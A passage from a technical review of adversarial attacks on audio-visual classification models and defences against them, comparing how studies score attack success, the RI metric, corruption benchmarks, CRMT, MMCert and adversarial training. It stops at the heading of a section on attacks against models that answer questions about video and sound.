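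A grid also makes failed attacks easier to spot. As with a single budget, increasing either budget can never make the best attack less damaging. A joint attack can leave one stream unchanged, so it should do at least as much damage as a one-input attack with the same budget for the other stream. If accuracy rises along a row or column as the budget grows, the attack at the larger budget missed a more damaging perturbation.

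Evaluators can save computation by testing the smallest budgets first. If an attack on a clip succeeds at one pair of audio and visual budgets, it also succeeds at any pair where neither budget is smaller, because the same altered clip is still allowed. A grid with four values for each budget, including zero, has 15 cells with an attack, but an evaluator can drop most clips early if the model is undefended.

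### What counts as a success

The term "attack success rate" has two meanings in this literature. *SoundBreak* defines it as the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong under attack. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a misclassification rate, apparently over all clips.

Tian and Xu's model labels 72.42% of unaltered Kinetics-Sounds clips correctly. An attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of 0% under *SoundBreak*'s rule, but 27.58% if success were measured as the misclassification rate.

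To convert one figure into the other, let c be the accuracy on unaltered clips, M the misclassification rate under attack, and s the share of initially correct clips that the attack turns wrong. If no clip that was wrong becomes right,

M = (1 − c) + c · s, so s = 1 − (1 − M) / c

The next table applies this to some of Zhang and colleagues' results. It assumes that their figures are misclassification rates and that their models are as accurate as Tian and Xu's, so the last column is only a rough guide:

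| Attack | Reported success | Share of correct clips turned wrong, if c = 72.42% |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, on seven unseen models | 30.2% | 3.6% |
| FGSM, on seven unseen models | 31.7% | 5.7% |
| MI-FGSM, on seven unseen models | 53.1% | 35.2% |
| FGSM, on the surrogate itself | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Combined attack, on all eight models | 95.2% | 93.4% |

The conversion hardly changes the headline figure, but it greatly changes the figures for the weaker attacks. Adding momentum to I-FGSM less than doubles its success rate in the reported figures but raises it almost tenfold in the converted ones.

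Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests that their results follow the misclassification rule. The numbers also fit, because their weakest transfer results are all close to 30%, roughly the lowest rate the rule would give if the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the clips without an attack. But an attack that fooled the models on 30% of the clips they had classified correctly would produce the same numbers. The two explanations can't be separated from the published results because Zhang and colleagues don't report the eight models' accuracy on unaltered clips. Publishing the success rate of a zero perturbation would show which rule they used.

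The choice of rule doesn't change the order of several attacks on the same model, because s rises whenever M does. It can change the order of two models. Suppose model A labels 90% of clips correctly and an attack turns 30% of those wrong, while model B labels 60% correctly and the attack turns 10% of those wrong:

| | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Misclassification rate | Share of correct clips turned wrong |
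|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 63% | 37% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 54% | 46% | 10% |

Model A is better by misclassification rate and model B by the other measure. This difference matters when testing defences, because a defence often lowers accuracy on unaltered clips. Both measures are valid, but accuracy under attack is probably more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, and A's is higher. The best solution is to publish accuracy both before and under attack, so that readers can calculate the other figures.

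In a transfer test, an evaluator who counts only correctly classified clips must also decide whether the surrogate, the target or all eight models have to get them right. The clips that all eight models get right are probably the easiest, so an attack may succeed less often on them.

### Scores that reward ignoring one input

Tian and Xu wanted a single number for each defence. Their first attempt was the average accuracy under three attacks:

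Avg = (A_sound + A_picture + A_both) / 3

The subscripts name what the attack changes. They noticed that a model can do well on this average by ignoring one input. A vision-only model, for instance, keeps all of its accuracy when an attack changes only the sound. An audio-visual model with a strong modality bias gets nearly the same benefit. They therefore proposed a second score, relative improvement or RI, which also includes accuracy on unaltered clips:

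RI = (C_m + Avg_m) − (C_n + Avg_n)

Here C is the accuracy on unaltered clips, m is the defended model and n is the undefended one. Despite its name, RI is an absolute difference in percentage points. It is meant to penalize a model that neglects one input, on the assumption that such a model will be less accurate on unaltered clips.

These are some of their results on MIT-MUSIC, under FGSM with a budget of 0.06 for each stream that the attack changes:

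| | No defence | Audio-only | Vision-only | PCL | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.46 | 59.62 | 81.73 | 83.65 | 90.38 |
| Sound attacked | 51.92 | 0.00 | 81.73 | 81.73 | 73.08 |
| Picture attacked | 45.19 | 59.62 | 11.54 | 37.50 | 53.85 |
| Both attacked | 15.38 | 0.00 | 11.54 | 36.54 | 42.31 |
| Avg | 37.50 | 19.87 | 34.94 | 51.91 | 56.41 |
| RI | 0.00 | −46.47 | −9.29 | 9.60 | 20.83 |

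PCL is a defence from image classification that groups the features of each class more tightly. Tian and Xu's full defence trains the sound and picture features to differ and uses stored features from the training data to clean up attacked ones. Its average accuracy on attacked clips is (73.08 + 53.85 + 42.31) / 3 = 56.41. Adding its accuracy on unaltered clips gives 146.79, compared with 125.96 for the undefended model, so RI is 20.83. Almost all of the gain comes from the attacked clips, since accuracy on unaltered clips rose by less than two points.

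On this dataset, RI works as intended for the two single-input models, which both score below zero. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, it makes the vision-only model look like a successful defence. That model scores 66.08% on unaltered clips and an average of 34.50% under attack, a total of 100.58. The undefended audio-visual model scores 72.42% and 23.61%, a total of 96.03. The vision-only model therefore gets an RI of +4.55, although it has no sound input. This is higher than the 4.02 scored by one of the real defences in the comparison, which trains the sound and picture features to be more similar.

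The vision-only model loses 6.34 points on unaltered clips but gains 10.89 points in its average across the three attacks. Most of that gain comes from the attack on the sound, where it scores 29.68 points more than the undefended model, which adds a third of that, 9.89 points, to its RI. Averaging only the other two attacks lowers its RI to −4.84.

A stronger attack makes the problem worse. Tian and Xu's supplement gives these RI scores under the momentum attack with the same budgets:

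| Model | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only | 16.03 | 12.49 | 11.43 |
| PCL | 21.15 | 19.44 | 8.21 |
| Full defence | 26.60 | 15.45 | 18.74 |

On MIT-MUSIC, the vision-only model's RI score rose from −9.29 under one attack to +16.03 under the other, although its reported accuracies are identical under both. The whole change comes from the undefended model, whose average accuracy fell from 37.50% to 12.18%. Because this baseline depends on the attack, RI scores from different attacks can't be compared.

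On Kinetics-Sounds, PCL beats the full defence. Tian and Xu consider PCL biased towards the picture, and their figures support this. Under FGSM, attacking the sound lowered PCL's accuracy on this dataset only from 64.50% to 63.43%. They acknowledge that evaluations should penalise biased models further but don't propose a new formula.

Benchmarks could easily add a comparison between every audio-visual model and the best single-input model on unaltered clips. A model that does worse than vision alone on these clips has gained nothing from the sound, even if it scores well under attack. PCL fails this test on Kinetics-Sounds (64.50% against 66.08% for vision alone) and on AVE (61.94% against 65.17%). The full defence passes it on all three datasets.

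A model with modality bias can still be robust. The vision-only model on Kinetics-Sounds withstands changes to the sound, and it does better than the undefended audio-visual model under a joint momentum attack. Someone who cares only about attacks on the sound might reasonably prefer it. RI combines how well a model resists attacks with how well it uses both inputs, but Tian and Xu don't justify the weighting, which counts accuracy on unaltered clips three times as much as accuracy under any one attack. Reporting all four accuracies separately avoids this problem.

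Even a plain average needs a definition next to it. Tian and Xu's comparison of fusion methods includes accuracy on unaltered clips as a fourth term in "Avg", so the same undefended model on MIT-MUSIC averages 50.24% in one table and 37.50% in another. The order of the five fusion methods happens to be the same with or without that term.

### Fixed corruptions and worst-case changes

*AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) is a public robustness benchmark for audio-visual models, but it contains no attacks. It corrupts the test clips of four datasets in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Each corruption affects the video and the audio as if from the same cause. Rain puts drops on the frames and the noise of heavy rain on the soundtrack. Smoke adds a grey haze and fire-engine sirens, and a crowd adds shadows of people and loud voices. Other corruptions include compression,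 several kinds of digital noise, and an underwater effect that tints the picture and muffles the sound. For most of the sound corruptions, the severity level sets the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

One of the models they tested is CAV-MAE, which learned from audio and video with parts of both hidden. On VGGSound, a set of YouTube clips in 309 classes, it labels 65.50% of unaltered clips correctly. At the highest severity its average over the 15 corruptions is 35.54%, a fall of 29.96 points. Maharana and colleagues also corrupted one stream at a time:

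| Dataset | Unaltered | Picture corrupted | Sound corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | 65.50% | 56.04% | 50.48% | 35.54% |
| Kinetics-2C | 88.10% | 75.46% | 81.03% | 58.15% |

On both datasets, corrupting sound and picture together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from corrupting each alone. The joint loss is about 30 points on each dataset, while the separate losses sum to 24.48 points on VGGSound and 19.71 on Kinetics-Sounds. When only one stream is corrupted, the model can partly rely on the other. The same model depends more on sound in one dataset and more on the picture in the other, so modality bias is partly a property of the data.

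These results can't replace testing with an attack, because a corruption doesn't depend on the model. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 66,150 sound readings, where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, shifting each reading by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moved the output by about 6.6. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.026. The two perturbations are equally large and would sound much the same, but the attacker's moves the output about 257 times as far. Random noise has to be far stronger to do the same damage, which is why corruption benchmarks use changes that anyone can see or hear.

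CAV-MAE's 35.54% is a mean over 15 corruptions, whereas an attacker would pick the worst one for each clip. Its accuracy ranges from 17.26% under compression to 54.88% under interference (rotated frames and random silences). If we counted a clip as correct only when the model gets it right under all 15 corruptions, accuracy could be no higher than 17.26% and would probably be much lower. Even then, the attacker would be choosing from only 15 options, whereas PGD searches a continuous space of perturbations.

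A test like AVRobustBench is suited to checking whether a camera system will still work in the rain. Accuracy under the worst small perturbation is a poor guide to performance in rain, and a model that works in rain may still fail when someone alters its input on purpose. For instance, one of Zhang and colleagues' models performed fairly well under random masking, but white-box FGSM fooled a closely related model most of the time.

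Corruption benchmarks also have scoring problems. Maharana and colleagues report absolute robustness, which is 1 minus the fall in accuracy, and relative robustness, which is accuracy on corrupted clips divided by accuracy on unaltered ones. On VGGSound, CAV-MAE scores 0.70 for absolute robustness and 0.54 for relative robustness. Wav2CLIP, a model that chooses a label by comparing the clip with text, has a higher absolute robustness of 0.81, but its accuracy fell from 24.32% to 4.99% and could not have fallen by the 30 points that CAV-MAE lost. Relative robustness gives the more sensible ranking here, with 0.21 for Wav2CLIP. It is also closely related to the attack success rate in *SoundBreak*, which equals 1 minus relative robustness if no misclassified clip becomes correctly classified.

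A fixed set of corrupted clips lets everyone test on exactly the same files. A white-box benchmark has to distribute a procedure instead, because the altered clips depend on the model being attacked. The organisers of a transfer benchmark could make adversarial examples on a few surrogate models and publish the files, so developers would only have to run their own models on them. But developers might then train on similar examples, producing models that resist those attacks and not others.

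### What a shared attack benchmark has to fix

Zhang and colleagues hope that their research "will serve as a benchmark for audio-visual robustness". For two groups to get comparable numbers from the same attack, they have to agree on at least eight things. The table shows which of them Zhang and colleagues specify, next to what Tian and Xu specified four years earlier:

| Item | Zhang and colleagues | Tian and Xu |
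|---|---|---|
| Data split | Proportions only | Number of clips in each part |
| Models | Eight combinations, with the encoders listed inconsistently | Full architecture, trained models released |
| Budgets | Symbols without values | Values, but no scale |
| Number of steps | Not given for the main results | Ten for PGD and momentum |
| Random restarts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scoring rule | Misclassification rate, without accuracy on unaltered clips | Accuracy before and under attack |
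| Code | None found | Released |
| Rule for adaptive attacks | None | None |

The older study comes closer to being a usable benchmark, even though its attacks are generic. Another group can't run Zhang and colleagues' attacks at the same settings and compare the results, though this doesn't make those attacks weaker.

Some of the missing items are easy to supply. Proportions such as 7:2:1 don't identify the test clips, so the organisers would need to publish a list and say what to do about clips that are no longer on YouTube. A test set with a tenth of the 15,516 Kinetics-Sounds clips has about 1,550. At 50% accuracy, the sampling error on a single score is then about 2.5 points in either direction. A lead of one or two points on one model therefore means little unless both methods ran on the same clips and the evaluator compares the results clip by clip.

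Some attacks process several copies of a clip at each step, so a benchmark should limit gradient computations as well as steps. It also needs a separate step size for each stream, since a good step size for pixels may be much too large for a quiet waveform. Each restart should draw new random starting points in both streams.

The rule for adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, is the hardest to write. Zhang and colleagues use their combined attack on every defence they test, including Tian and Xu's, and don't describe any changes for particular defences. Tian and Xu train their model to lower the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features, which the misalignment attack is also designed to lower. The misalignment term may therefore have little effect on this defence, and an attacker who knew about the training might drop the term or reverse its sign. A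 fixed attack could then make the defence look more robust than it is.

For image models, RobustBench accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy. The same rule would work for models with two inputs. The organisers would run one standard attack on every model, and anyone who found more damaging clips within both budgets could submit them. To check a submission, the organisers would only need to measure the two perturbations and run the model once on each clip, however long the attacker had searched.

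## Testing defences and robust training

Most defences for audio-visual models have been tested only against attacks their developers chose. Several defences lost much of their apparent benefit when they were later tested against a stronger or different attack. Adversarial training held up best in two separate comparisons. Zhang and colleagues built a version that needs less computation and report that it beats the best earlier method by about two points, but they used the same attack to train and evaluate it.

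### Separating the streams and cleaning their features

Tian and Xu's defence has two parts. One adds the cosine similarity between the sound features and the picture features to the cross-entropy loss, so training pushes the two vectors apart. They reason that an attack has more trouble moving a clip into another class if the clips of each class lie close together in feature space. Making a dog's bark and a dog's picture produce similar features would pack the class more tightly, but the second stream would then add little new information. They therefore keep the streams apart and expect the cross-entropy to keep each class compact within each stream.

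The other part is a memory bank, which stores the features of K training clips as the columns of a matrix M, one matrix for the sound and one for the picture. When a clip arrives, the defence looks for a combination of stored features that comes close to the clip's own features f:

minimise over α: ‖f − Mα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁

The list α contains the weight given to each stored clip, and the last term penalises using many of them. Suppose an attack raises the third feature of a clip from 0 to 0.8, but that feature is 0 in every stored clip. No combination of stored clips can reproduce the 0.8, so the reconstruction has 0 there, and averaging it with the input features gives 0.4. Tian and Xu found that this average works better than the reconstruction alone.

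The memory bank removes changes that are unlike anything in the training data. It can't remove a change that makes a dog's features look like a guitar's, because it stores guitar features too. An adaptive attack could target the stored features of a wrong class, but Tian and Xu don't describe one.

Under joint FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, the undefended model labelled 16 of 104 videos correctly. The memory bank alone raised this to 21, the separation term alone to 38, and the two together to 44. Under the momentum attack, the model with both defences labelled only 19 videos correctly. On Kinetics-Sounds, its accuracy under that attack was 9.99%, compared with 0.32% for the undefended model.

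It is also unclear whether the defence helps because it separates the audio and visual streams. Tian and Xu trained another model with the opposite term, which makes the two streams more similar. Under the joint momentum attack on Kinetics-Sounds, this model scored 13.89%, better than the full defence. The full defence scored much higher when the attack changed only the sound (44.72% against 17.65%), so its main benefit on this dataset may be to limit the damage from a corrupted soundtrack.

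### Leaving out the altered input

Yang, Lin and colleagues worked with three inputs, so that two clean ones could outweigh an altered one. Their defence adds a small network that receives the features of all three and outputs four probabilities: one for each input having been altered, and one for no alteration. A new fusion layer computes four versions of the fused features, three that each leave out a different input and one that uses them all. It then adds the four versions together, weighted by the probabilities.

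For example, the small network might give a kitchen clip a probability of 0.90 that the frames are altered, 0.03 that the motion is, 0.02 that the sound is and 0.05 that none of them are. The version without the frames then makes up 90% of the result. The altered frames still have some influence, because the other three versions include them.

To train the defence, they attack each input in turn and update the small network and the fusion layers, leaving the three encoders unchanged. The fusion layers learn to name the action, and the small network learns which input the attack changed. On their driving task, they train only about 3% of the model's parameters. But on EPIC-Kitchens, the task closest to audio-visual event recognition, they train 57.9 million parameters, compared with 30.8 million in the encoders.

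Yang, Lin and colleagues tested the defence with ten-step PGD computed through the whole defended model, including the small network. The figures below are the share of EPIC-Kitchens clips for which the model named the whole action correctly. The last column is for two-input models that never receive the altered input:

| What the attack changes | No defence | Robust fusion | Model without that input |
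|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

The small network picked out altered frames 73.4% of the time and altered sound 84.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It recognised only 66.8% of unaltered clips as unaltered. These false alarms seem to have done little harm, since accuracy on unaltered clips did not fall.

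This is a better test than Tian and Xu's, because the attacker knows about the defence. It still isn't fully adaptive, because the attack maximises the ordinary classification loss, whereas a tailored attack could also try to make the small network identify a clean input as the attacked one. Yang, Lin and colleagues left attacks on several inputs at once to future work. If an attacker changes two of the three inputs, the altered inputs are in the majority.

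With only sound and picture there is no majority, so a disagreement between the two can't show which one an attacker changed, or whether anyone changed either. A detector might still work by recognising altered features instead of comparing inputs, but an attacker could learn to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues list robust fusion among their baselines but don't name it among the defences they attacked, so the evidence on how it handles one altered input still comes mainly from its developers' own tests.

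### Mixing clips during training

Li and colleagues wanted something cheaper than adversarial training. They used mix-up, which blends two training clips and their labels:

x̃_a = αx_a,i + (1 − α)x_a,j, and the same for the picture and the label

With α = 0.7, a clip of a dog and a clip of a guitar are combined into one that is 70% dog and 30% guitar in both audio and video, and the model has to predict those proportions. This encourages its output to change gradually between clips instead of jumping at a boundary.

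Their version mixes only clips from classes with a convexity below 0.5 and a density above a fixed threshold. To measure a class's convexity, they draw 2,000 random points on lines between pairs of its feature vectors and calculate the share that the model still assigns to that class. Density is how closely packed the training clips are in the outer part of the region the class occupies. On AudioSet, classes with higher convexity tended to lose less performance under attack.

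They tested the result with a joint 20-step PGD attack. The AudioSet scores are mean average precision:

| Training | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 |
| Adversarial training | 0.397 | 0.199 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, mix-up raised accuracy under attack from 5.0% to 15.2%. The paper reports no adversarial training on this dataset. It concludes that mix-up can protect a model as well as adversarial training does, with less computation.

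That conclusion depends on the choice of measure and on a surprisingly weak result for adversarial training, which gained less than two points. On AUC, the chance that a clip containing an event ranks above one that doesn't, adversarial training did slightly better than mix-up (0.900 against 0.891). There is also reason to expect mix-up to do worse in general, because it smooths the model's output along lines between training clips, while an attack can follow any direction and takes the one in which the loss rises fastest.

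### A bound on the smallest harmful change

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, asked how far an attacker must change a clip before its label can change. They analyse a model that concatenates its features and applies one linear layer. The gap between the score of the correct class and that of a rival class is then

gap = c_a ζ_a + c_v ζ_v + β

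Here ζ_a is the margin of the sound, or how far its features lie on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes, and ζ_v is the same for the picture. The factors c_a and c_v measure how strongly the final layer weights each margin, and β is a constant. The numbers τ_a and τ_v limit how fast each margin can change, so altering the sound by an amount r_a, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, moves ζ_a by at most τ_a r_a.

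The label can change only if the gap reaches zero. Altering the sound by r_a and the picture by r_v lowers the gap by at most c_a τ_a r_a + c_v τ_v r_v. For a perturbation of total size r, where r² = r_a² + r_v², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that sum to r times the square root below. The smallest perturbation that can change the label to the rival class is therefore at least

gap / √( (c_a τ_a)² + (c_v τ_v)² )

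Suppose a dog clip has c_a = 2, ζ_a = 1 and τ_a = 3 for the sound, c_v = 1, ζ_v = 2 and τ_v = 1 for the picture, and β = 0. The gap is 4 and the bound is 4/√37, or about 0.66. If the attacker can change only the sound, the bound is 4/6, or about 0.67, so adding access to the picture makes almost no difference. If the attacker can change only the picture, the bound is 4. Halving c_a to 1 reduces the gap to 3 but raises the joint bound to about 0.95, because the model relies less on the sound, which is its more fragile stream.

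Yang, Wei and colleagues use the bound to explain why modality preference, their term for modality bias, is harmful. A model tends to learn from whichever stream is easier. Once that stream is good enough, training does little to improve the other, whose margin stays small. The preferred stream also gets a large factor c. If it is also fragile, an attack on it alone is nearly as damaging as a joint attack.

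Their ordinary model on Kinetics-Sounds fits this account. Its accuracy was 64.3% on unaltered clips, 61.6% when PGD attacked the picture and 11.0% when PGD attacked the sound. The sound was also the more useful stream, since accuracy fell to 23.0% without it and to 48.0% without the picture.

Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead found that the picture was dominant on their versions of this dataset. Yang, Wei and colleagues gave their model three frames per clip and used a ResNet18 for each stream, whereas Li and colleagues used a video encoder designed for motion. So designers of a defence shouldn't assume that a particular stream is the weak one, even when the dataset stays the same.

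### Training to raise the bound

This analysis leads to a training method called certifiable robust multi-modal training (CRMT). In an ordinary final layer, it is hard to raise the margins and adjust the factors c at the same time, because both depend on the same weights. CRMT therefore gives each stream its own set of class vectors, all of length one and at right angles to each other. It also gives each stream a separate weight for each class, which sets how much the stream counts for that class.

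Training then has two steps. The first adds a term to the cross-entropy loss to raise the margin of whichever stream currently does worse. The second freezes the encoders and class vectors and changes only the stream weights, to raise a version of the bound above. In an ablation on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the right-angled vectors did not improve robustness by themselves, but each of the two steps did.

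A bound like this is "certifiable" only if the τ values are true upper limits and the calculation covers every rival class. An estimate of τ from a sample of clips can be too low if the sample misses the steepest ones. The main results are also accuracies under attack, which can overstate robustness. The bound adds a change in the sound to a change in the picture as if both had the same unit, which is the same problem as setting ε_a equal to ε_v.

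Yang, Wei and colleagues also re-tested several older methods. These are the accuracies under a joint PGD attack with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. UCF101 has frames and optical flow instead of sound:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8% | 43.1% | 5.6% |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 37.6% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Mix-up | 32.7% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| CRMT | 46.8% | 43.3% | 12.4% |
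| Adversarial training | 50.7% | 59.8% | 40.9% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2% | 60.2% | 41.4% |

On all three datasets in the re-test, adversarial training outperformed every method that didn't include it. It led mix-up by 18 points on Kinetics-Sounds and by more on the other two, reversing Li and colleagues' result. The reversal could have several causes, because the two studies used different models and budgets, and the re-test's version of mix-up may have lacked the rules for choosing classes. On UCF101, the model did worse with either mix-up or Tian and Xu's defence than with no defence.

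Adding CRMT to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds but by only about half a point on each of the other two datasets. Even the larger gain came mostly from better accuracy on unaltered clips, which rose from 65.6% with adversarial training alone to 76.2% with the combination. Under attack, adversarial training alone kept 77% of its accuracy and the combination kept 79%. The combined model is still the better one to use, but it isn't much more resistant to attacks.

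The budget of 0.5 is also small. If an attacker spread it evenly over a single colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, each value would change by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step. An attacker can concentrate the changes on fewer pixels, but these results provide little evidence about robustness to the larger budgets that Tian and Xu used.

Yang, Wei and colleagues also tried an attack that shifts the joint features instead of raising the classification loss. The combined method still scored higher than adversarial training, at 68.9% against 58.8%. But both models scored higher than under PGD, so this attack was the weaker test.

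### A guarantee from voting on samples

*MMCert*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), gives multimodal models a guarantee that needs no τ. The defended model classifies many random samples of the input, each containing only a few elements of each stream, such as pixels or video frames, and outputs the label with the most votes.

Suppose a clip has n_a pieces of sound and n_v frames, and every vote uses k_a of the pieces and k_v of the frames. If an attacker changes r_a pieces and r_v frames, in any way at all, the chance that a vote includes none of them is

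q = [ C(n_a − r_a, k_a) / C(n_a, k_a) ] × [ C(n_v − r_v, k_v) / C(n_v, k_v) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Votes that include no altered element come out as before. At worst, every other vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which lowers the winner's share by at most 1 − q and raises the runner-up's by at most 1 − q. The label is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2(1 − q).

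For example, a clip might have 60 frames and 60 short pieces of sound, with each vote using four of each. If the attacker changes two frames and one piece of sound, q is about 0.87 × 0.93, or 0.81, and the label is safe if the winner leads by more than about 38 percentage points. In practice, the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

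MMCert's guarantee covers a different threat from the attacks in this report. It allows for huge changes to a few elements, whereas FGSM, PGD and the combined attack make small changes to nearly all of them. If an attacker changes every frame, every vote includes altered elements, so q is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. MMCert and CRMT can't be ranked by their certified figures, because their budgets measure different things.

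### When protecting one stream weakens the other

Adversarial training on one channel can also weaken another, according to a finding cited in a 2026 survey. The bound above shows how this could happen. If training attacks only the sound, the model may lower its loss most easily by relying on the picture instead of learning more robust sound features.

In the dog example, suppose such training lowers c_a from 2 to 0.5 and raises c_v from 1 to 2, while the margins and the τ values stay the same. The gap becomes 4.5. The smallest change that could alter the label rises from 0.67 to 3 for the sound but falls from 4 to 2.25 for the picture.

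PCL, the image defence in Tian and Xu's comparison, shows the same pattern, although it doesn't train on attacked clips. On the AVE dataset, it raised accuracy under an FGSM attack on the sound from 40.55% to 61.69%, but lowered accuracy under an attack on the picture from 24.88% to 17.91%.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. When Yang, Wei and colleagues ran adversarial training on both streams of Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 36.9% under PGD attacks on the sound, and slightly, from 61.6% to 63.2%, under PGD attacks on the picture. But an evaluator can detect the problem only by attacking each stream separately after training, because a good result on the stream that the training protected doesn't show whether the other is robust.

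### Cheaper adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost of adversarial training by sharing perturbations between neighbouring frames:

1. Divide the clip into segments.
2. Sample a fraction of the frames and sound in each segment.
3. Make several altered copies of what was sampled.
4. Use the combined attack to find one perturbation for the sound and one for the picture that work across the sample.
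5. Apply them to the whole segment, and train on the resulting clip.

If a 60-frame clip is divided into six segments and two frames are sampled from each, the attack processes 12 frames instead of 60. If computation is proportional to the number of frames, a ten-step attack then takes about as much computation as two full passes through the network instead of ten, and each training update takes about three times as much as usual instead of eleven. With five copies of every sampled frame, however, the attack processes 60 frames again and saves no computation.

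Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between robustness and training time by varying the sampling ratio. Sampling more frames improved robustness but made training slower. Beyond a certain point, extra frames added training time but hardly any robustness.

Sharing one perturbation across each segment also limits the attack used in training. In this example, that attack can use only six different perturbations for the picture, while the combined attack defined for testing can change each of the 60 frames separately. The training attack therefore searches a smaller set, and the loss it finds may be well below the true maximum, although the difference could be small because neighbouring frames are similar. One way to check is to attack the trained model with perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame within a segment, which its training never included.

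The other half of the method is a curriculum that makes training harder and then easier in cycles. Three settings rise together: the share of the clip affected by random sampling, the share of units that the fusion layer randomly switches off (dropout), and the number of attack steps. Zhang and colleagues introduced the curriculum because adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack it uses, and they hope that varied attacks will prevent this.

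They tested the curriculum on one of their eight models, which uses ResNet for the picture, VGG for the sound and fusion by sum. The gains are over standard adversarial training:

| Setting | Gain in clips defended |
|---|---|
| Both ratios fixed at 20% | 3.8 points |
| Both ratios rise steadily from 5% to 20% | 4.6 points |
| Both ratios follow a cosine curve from 5% to 20% | 5.2 points |

Most of the gain comes from the random masking. Changing the ratios over time adds at most 1.4 points on one model, or about 22 of the 1,550 test clips. Fixing both ratios at 5%, or masking 40% of the model without sampling frames, worked less well. The appendix is inconsistent about what the ratios mean, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which definition is right. At 5%, the ratio is the share of frames masked, but at 20% it is the share of frames used to make the adversarial examples.

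### What the combined attack showed

Zhang and colleagues then tested five defences on all eight models against white-box versions of the combined attack: Tian and Xu's defence, mix-up, standard adversarial training on ten-step PGD, CRMT with adversarial training, and their own method. The three that train on adversarial examples outperformed the other two by 10.9 points. Zhang and colleagues' method beat CRMT, the runner-up, by 2.28 points on average on Kinetics-Sounds and by 2.2 points on MIT-MUSIC.

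The larger gap, between defences with and without adversarial training, is credible because it agrees with the re-test by Yang, Wei and colleagues, who used different models and an attack without terms for timing or similarity. It also doesn't depend on which attacks the defences were trained against, since standard adversarial training and CRMT used ordinary attacks and still did better than the two defences without adversarial training.

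The lead over CRMT is much less certain. It is 2.28 points on Kinetics-Sounds, or about 35 test clips per model, and 2.2 points on MIT-MUSIC, or about three videos. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues' method trains on the combined attack and CRMT doesn't. Training on the test attack should improve a model's results against it, even if the model is no more robust in general. Given that advantage, a lead of only about two points is arguably unimpressive.

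An invented example shows how this could distort the comparison:

| | Tested with PGD | Tested with the combined attack | Withstands both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD | 45% | 41% | 39% |
| Trained on the combined attack | 40% | 43% | 37% |

Each model is better against the attack it trained on. Judged by the middle column alone, the second model looks better, but it withstands both attacks on fewer clips. Training CRMT on the combined attack as well would help explain the difference, because any remaining lead would have to come from the shared perturbations or the curriculum.

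CRMT gives each stream its own class vectors, but four of the eight models in the comparison fuse the streams by sum and apply one set of weights to both. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted CRMT to those models, and an awkward adaptation could account for part of the gap.

### Telling real robustness from its imitations

At least three things could produce a good score under the combined attack. The model may be robust, it may have fitted that attack, or its gradients may be too misleading for the attack to work. These predict different results in further tests:

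| Test | If the model is robust | If it fitted one attack | If its gradients mislead attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong gradient attack it never trained on | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may stay high |
| Transfer attacks and random search | Do less damage than white-box attacks | Usually do less damage than the best white-box attack | Can do more damage than white-box attacks |
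| A very large budget | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy may level off above chance |
| An attack adapted to the defence | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and several restarts would be a good unfamiliar attack because its loss and step sizes differ from those of the combined attack. It wouldn't be enough alone because, like the combined attack, it needs useful gradients. The transfer attacks and random search in the second row therefore matter too, even though they are usually weaker.

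Nothing in Zhang and colleagues' method obviously blocks gradients. Dropout is normally switched off after training, but if it stayed on during the test, the attacker would have to average gradients over many runs. The low-step phases of the curriculum should also be checked, because adversarial training with a single step sometimes produces a model that withstands FGSM but fails under PGD. This happens because the model has learned to make a single step ineffective. Raising the number of steps later in the cycle should reduce this risk, and a long PGD attack on the finished model would test whether it did.

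Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs from different random starting parameters, so the 2.28-point difference could be due to chance. Their eight models help somewhat to rule this out, because a method only as good as CRMT would beat it on all eight just once in 256 times if the results were independent. But the models share the same few encoders and the same test clips, so the results aren't fully independent. Three to five runs of each method, compared clip by clip, would settle whether the difference is due to chance.

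The simplest missing figure is accuracy on unaltered clips. Without it, readers can't tell whether a model that leads by 2.28 points under attack is harder to attack or just better at classifying clips. Defences can change performance on unaltered clips by more than that. CRMT with adversarial training gained almost 12 points of accuracy over ordinary training on Kinetics-Sounds, and Li and colleagues' adversarial training lost 3 points of mean average precision on AudioSet.

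## Attacks on models that answer questions about video and sound

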